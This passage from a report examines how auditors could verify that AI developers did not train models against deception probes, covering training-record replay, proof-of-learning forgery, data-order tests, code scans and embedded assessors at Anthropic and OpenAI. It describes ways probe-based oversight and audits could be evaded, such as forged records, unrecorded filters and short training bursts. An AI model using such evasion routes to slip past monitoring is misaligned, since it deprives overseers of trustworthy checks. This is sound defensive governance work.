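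### One check, step by step

A developer could invent a clean record after training, so it has to commit to the record before it knows which parts the auditor will check. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, describe such a procedure for a client who pays another company to fine-tune a model:

1. Before training, the two sides fix the starting weights and the settings, and the client publishes a hash of the dataset. To test a compliance claim, they would also have to fix the reward code and the data filters.
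2. During training, the company hashes a record of every step, and links the hashes so that nobody can reorder them. Every few steps it saves a checkpoint containing the weights, the optimizer's internal numbers, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data.
3. After the last step, the company seals the run by handing over hashes that cover every record and the final weights. Any later change to the record would no longer match them.
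4. Only then does a random draw select the steps to check.
5. For each selected step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, reruns training up to that step, and compares the results with the record.

Xia and colleagues tried this on a 100-step fine-tuning run of Qwen2.5-7B in which they had planted three faults. The random draw selected ten steps. The checking program accepted seven and then rejected step 35, where the recorded size of the weight update was zero but the rerun gave 0.085. Separate targeted checks caught the other two faults, a false loss report and a skipped update. Training took 363 seconds and the random check took 145.

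The comparison is bit for bit, so it can detect even a tiny probe penalty, which would normally change at least one bit of the weights or optimizer state. A penalty that changed no bits would have had no effect on that training step.

The auditor can rerun a modest random sample of training steps rather than the whole run, just as they can read a random sample of what the reward code received. If a probe was used in 1 percent of steps, 299 random checks have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those steps, however long the run is. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, reaching a random step takes about 50 steps of rerunning, so these checks would require about 15,000 steps, or 1.5 percent of a million-step run.

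Random checks are much less likely to catch a short burst of training. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers made a model far less harmful with only 50 steps of training against a probe. If a developer did this once in a million-step run, 299 random checks would find it less than 5 percent of the time, even counting the steps rerun during the checks.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of catching faults by more often checking steps with unusual losses or update sizes. This cut the median audit time by 49 to 67 percent for steps with a quadrupled learning rate, but made the audit 38 percent longer for skipped updates, because those steps didn't stand out. They also set the number of checks using their knowledge of where the faults were. A weak probe penalty might not stand out either, so an auditor probably shouldn't rely on these signals to find one.

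### From proof-of-learning to exact replay

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia and Yaghini, 2021) introduced the idea of rerunning selected parts of training to settle disputes over who had trained a model. It argued that forging a training record would take at least as much work as training. The verifier accepts small errors to allow for differences in hardware, which may let a weak probe penalty go undetected. For example, if a stretch of training moved the weights a distance of 10 and the verifier tolerates a 5 percent error, any rerun that ends within 0.5 of the recorded weights passes.

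Several papers, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, refuted the argument about forgery by finding ways to fake a record. Choi and colleagues describe two of these methods. A forger can choose "random" starting weights that are already close to the finished model, or design training examples that push the weights wherever the forger wants. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed robustness to forgery as unsolved, along with scaling the method to large models.

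Choi and colleagues counter both tricks by computing the random seed from hashes of all the training data. Changing one bit of one example then changes the starting weights and the order of the data, so a forger can't tailor an example to a particular moment in training. This check and their test for temporary overfitting, applied to 1 percent of the data, together use about 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training.

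The overfitting test wouldn't reveal a probe penalty applied to the declared data, since the model would still learn from that data, but rerunning the segment might. The seed defense also fails for RL, because the training data doesn't exist until the model generates it. RL is also where a developer would be most likely to use a probe's score as a reward.

Later work tried to remove the tolerance for errors. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) trained at higher precision, rounded the intermediate results, and passed some rounding decisions to the auditor. This reproduced training exactly across three types of GPU, for models of up to 117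 million parameters. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead made all hardware perform the operations in the same order.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used that approach in *OPEN-1B* to pretrain a 1.61-billion-parameter model. They published the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so anyone can rerun a step on an ordinary processor or a consumer GPU and compare the result with the published run. Training took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs and was about five times slower than with standard optimized software. Xia and colleagues accept a narrower guarantee, in which the auditor needs the same type of hardware and software as the trainer. In their tests at 7 billion parameters, their method made training 13 to 50 percent slower.

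*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces the overhead further by recording a compressed fingerprint of the weights at every step and occasionally replaying steps. Its fast version assumes that the trainer can't tamper with an obfuscated program that signs the record. To save storage, the trainer in *SciCheck* (2026) commits to the checkpoints after each pass through the data, learns which ones the verifier wants, and deletes the rest. However, *SciCheck* measures the distance between the rerun and the record, so it again needs a tolerance.

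A zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a computation was done correctly and reveals nothing else about the inputs, could in principle replace the rerun. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) wrote in *zkDL* that they knew of no earlier proof of training that scaled to networks with a million parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) limits the work to the small set of weights that LoRA adds and combines the proofs of individual steps into one certificate. Proving full training is still far too slow. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite a system that needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an older image network. At that rate, proving a million steps one after another would take about 28 years.

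Liang and colleagues therefore prove only how a finished model performs, not how the developer trained it. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor chooses the texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. A similar proof might help with forensics by letting an auditor run a probe test without seeing the weights, because a frozen probe's score is also computed from a single pass through the model.

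| Method | Largest language model | Reported cost | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training compute | Whether the model learned from the declared data |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion | Training about 5 times slower | Any pretraining step, on ordinary hardware |
| Liu and Sharma | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Random steps, and whether certain data was used |
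| Xia and colleagues | 14 billion | Training 13–50% slower, measured at 7 billion | Random fine-tuning steps, on matching hardware |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 131 seconds to prove the main operations | Only the finished model's performance |

These models are small by frontier standards, and the training was mostly pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) warns that exact replication is especially hard for RL with learned reward models. A workable compromise might be to log every answer with its reward. The auditor could then recompute a sample of rewards from the committed code, and separately rerun the weight updates with the logged rewards. If an answer's logged reward is 0.7 but the code computes 1.0, something outside the code changed the reward.

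### Matching a declared record to the finished model

Most existing models have no sealed record. If the developer can at least provide the order of a model's training data, an auditor can test that order against the finished weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) developed this test to detect whether one model was built on another. It works because models memorize recent training examples slightly better than older ones.

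The auditor takes a random sample of *n* training examples. For each example *x*, the auditor computes

log(p_model(x) / p_ref(x))

where p_model(x) is the probability the audited model gives to the text, and p_ref(x) is the probability given by an independent reference model, which serves the same purpose as in the distillation test. The auditor then computes the rank correlation ρ between these values and the examples' positions in training. If the developer shuffled the data and the model has nothing to do with that shuffle, then

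t = ρ√((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

approximately follows a standard normal distribution when *n* is large. As with the random number that a publisher adds to an article, the shuffle supplies the false positive rate, so the auditor needs no clean controls.

The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but they can be detected with a large sample. With ρ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, *t* is about 1, and a value at least that large occurs by chance about one time in six. With a million examples, *t* is about 10, and the probability falls below 10⁻²³.

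Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the probability of matching the original model's data order so strongly by chance was at most 10⁻⁸. One 7-billion-parameter model still matched the order of its first pass through the data even after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens.

They also found that the documentation for Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers had been using to study training, was very probably wrong. According to the documentation, the model was trained on a dataset with duplicates removed, but the finished model's weights matched the order of the version that still had the duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

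A developer could cheat by sorting the examples by the probability the finished model assigns them and declaring that this was the training order. The auditor therefore needs a hash of the order, made before training, or a seed that determines it. Passing the test shows only that the declared data influenced the model. A developer who trained on that data in that order, with a probe penalty in the loss, would probably pass easily.

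### What a truthful record can leave out

If a developer trains ten models, records each run honestly, and uses a deception probe to decide which to release, an auditor could replay every step of the released model's training and find no probe. Choi and colleagues' scheme allows this, because it lets the trainer add a random number to the seed to run several experiments on the same data. To find out about the other nine runs, the auditor needs a log of all large runs and a way to check it against the developer's use of its computers.

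Training records can also miss filtering that happened before they began. If a probe filtered the data before the developer hashed it, a rerun will reproduce every recorded step without revealing the filtering. For a similar reason, Xia and colleagues exclude from their threat model harmful data that the client has committed to. The record should therefore cover the raw data, the filtering code and the list of rejected documents. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* covers part of this by committing the trainer to the data sources, the preprocessing code and the eligibility rules. An auditor could rerun the filter on a few thousand rejected documents and check that it rejects the same ones for the stated reasons.

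Reward models cause a similar problem. The committed code might identify the grader that scored the answers only by its hash. If the developer trained that grader to imitate a probe, its scores would train the new model toward outputs the probe would score highly, even if the developer read no activations during that training. The grader therefore needs a training record too, as does every earlier model whose outputs the developer used. This chain will probably eventually reach a model with no usable record. Redwood Research expects OpenAI's staff to find it very hard to identify such effects in their older models.

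Finally, a training record contains the computations that were run, but not the reasons for them. If an engineer removes a dataset because probe scores suggest it is causing trouble, the record will contain only the remaining data. The auditor would have to learn about the probe's role from meeting notes or from the engineer.

### Who gets to see the record

A full record contains nearly everything a developer wants to keep from its competitors. Choi and colleagues' protocol requires the developer to disclose its data, weights and code to the verifier. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that encryption alone doesn't solve this, because the verifier has to decrypt the weights to rerun training. It suggests relying on outside verifiers who are legally bound to secrecy.

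*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a computer cluster that both sides trust. The verifier holds only hashes of the data and checkpoints. The developer confirms that the cluster can't communicate with the outside world or store anything permanently, then loads these files onto it. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes and runs the check. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a similar approach on a smaller scale, in which selected blocks of layers are recomputed inside a protected area of a processor. The blocks have to be small enough to fit there, and the client has to trust the hardware maker.

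Both schemes can hide the training method from the auditor, but an auditor looking for a probe has to understand the method. If the reward code stays secret, a successful rerun shows only that the developer ran the code it committed to. That code could contain a probe, so at least one trusted person or program has to read it.

### Code scans and assessors inside the laboratories

Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many ideal verification methods aren't yet feasible, but that more access, such as physical inspections, can often replace them. Developers have started to offer more access and can already scan their own code.

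OpenAI automatically scanned past runs and found that it had mistakenly graded reasoning. A scan for probes would look for code that copies activations out of the model, files of probe weights, and rewards that depend on either. This may be easier than finding leaks of reasoning, because extracting activations takes dedicated code. But searching for the word "probe" won't find a probe that runs on another server under the name "quality score". Recomputing rewards from their declared inputs would be a better way to find it.

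Redwood Research thinks OpenAI's system may have reliably solved the company's problem of accidentally training on reasoning. It also warns that such mistakes will become more likely as developers hand more of their work to AI systems, which seem likely to miss them.

Evaluators who work inside a company can look for things that no scan covers. In September, Anthropic argued in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that such evaluators could watch models during training and verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments. It acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what they should see or how they should report it. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

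Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report, quotes the terms on which Anthropic gives independent researchers employee-level access. The team has six members, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, which would matter if a finding about a probe also revealed something about the architecture.

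OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Goodfire, and the research organizations Apollo Research and Transluce as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control. Their access will be limited to an agreed scope, and they may publicly explain the limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.

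Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these terms fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outsiders employee-level access. The difference matters for a compliance claim because an assessor with a narrow scope may not be allowed to inspect the reward code. Neither Apollo's plan nor Transluce's is designed to find out whether OpenAI trains on probes, but Apollo's does cover whether training encourages subversion, which could give its staff a reason to ask about training on probes.

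Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on final checkpoints could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. A precise statement that no probe was used in training would suit this approach well.

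### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it can detect | Main cost | What the auditor has to trust | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of a sealed record | Any difference between the committed code and the steps checked | Slower training, storage and reruns | That the record covers filters, graders and earlier models | Someone with the data, checkpoints and suitable hardware |
| Scan of training code | A probe in a loss, reward, label or filter | Staff time | That this code produced the model | The developer or a resident assessor |
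| Resident assessors | Unrecorded runs, informal use of probes, misleading records | Salaries and office access | That the developer doesn't hide systems or staff from them | Organizations the developer admits |
| Data-order test | A false account of the training data | Running the model on up to hundreds of millions of tokens | That the developer fixed the order beforehand | Anyone with the order and the model's token probabilities |
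| Probe and weight tests | Internal changes that training against a probe may cause | Clean controls | That the controls resemble the real training | Anyone with the weights |

Records may also be cheaper. In the earlier example, 30 clean controls for a $400,000 final stage would cost $12 million. If the overhead that Xia and colleagues measured applied to that stage, recording it would add $54,000 to $200,000, plus the cost of the reruns. Frontier training uses far more GPUs at once, so its overhead could be much higher.

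A developer has to start keeping training records before training begins. Forensic tests are the only option if a model was trained without records or its developer refuses to cooperate.

### A joint procedure

An auditor with the developer's cooperation could combine the methods like this:

1. Before training, the developer commits to its code, raw data, filters, graders and starting weights, and registers every large run it plans. The auditor also sets up the randomized test with 1,000 probes.
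2. During training, the developer hashes each step and saves checkpoints. Resident assessors compare the list of runs with the use of the computers.
3. After the developer seals the record, one team runs the forensic tests without seeing the code, so that what they expect to find doesn't influence how they read the results.
4. A second team scans the code and recomputes a random sample of rewards and filter decisions.
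5. The auditor replays random steps from the whole run, and many more from any stage in which a probe suddenly got worse.
6. The auditor runs the data-order test, then publishes the results of every check, including those that found nothing.

Step 5 is meant to catch short bursts of training that random replay could miss. If 50 steps of training against a probe shifted the probe's scores sharply, comparing checkpoints could narrow the search to a few hundred steps, which the auditor could then replay in full. The auditor still needs the random checks, because a developer might know how to avoid a visible shift.

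Training records and forensic tests will sometimes disagree. If the records show that a probe was used in the reward but the tests find nothing, the developer still broke its promise not to train against interpretability tools, and the tests missed a real case. If the tests flag the model but replaying the records finds nothing, the cause may be innocent, but the auditor should look most closely at the parts of training where the records are least complete, such as filters and older graders.

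How much it helps to combine training records with forensic tests depends on what the records cover. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability of a breach is 10 percent, split evenly between two kinds. In the first, the probe is in the recorded training code. In the second, it is in a filter or earlier model that the record omits. If replay and code scans catch 95 percent of the first kind, none of the second, and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers the probability only to 5.5 percent. If a forensic test that catches 60 percent of the first kind and 30 percent of the second, with 10 percent false positives, also comes back clean, the probability falls to 4.3 percent. If the record instead covered filters and earlier models, so that replay and code scans caught 80 percent of the second kind, a clean result would lower the probability to 1.4 percent without any forensic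 test.
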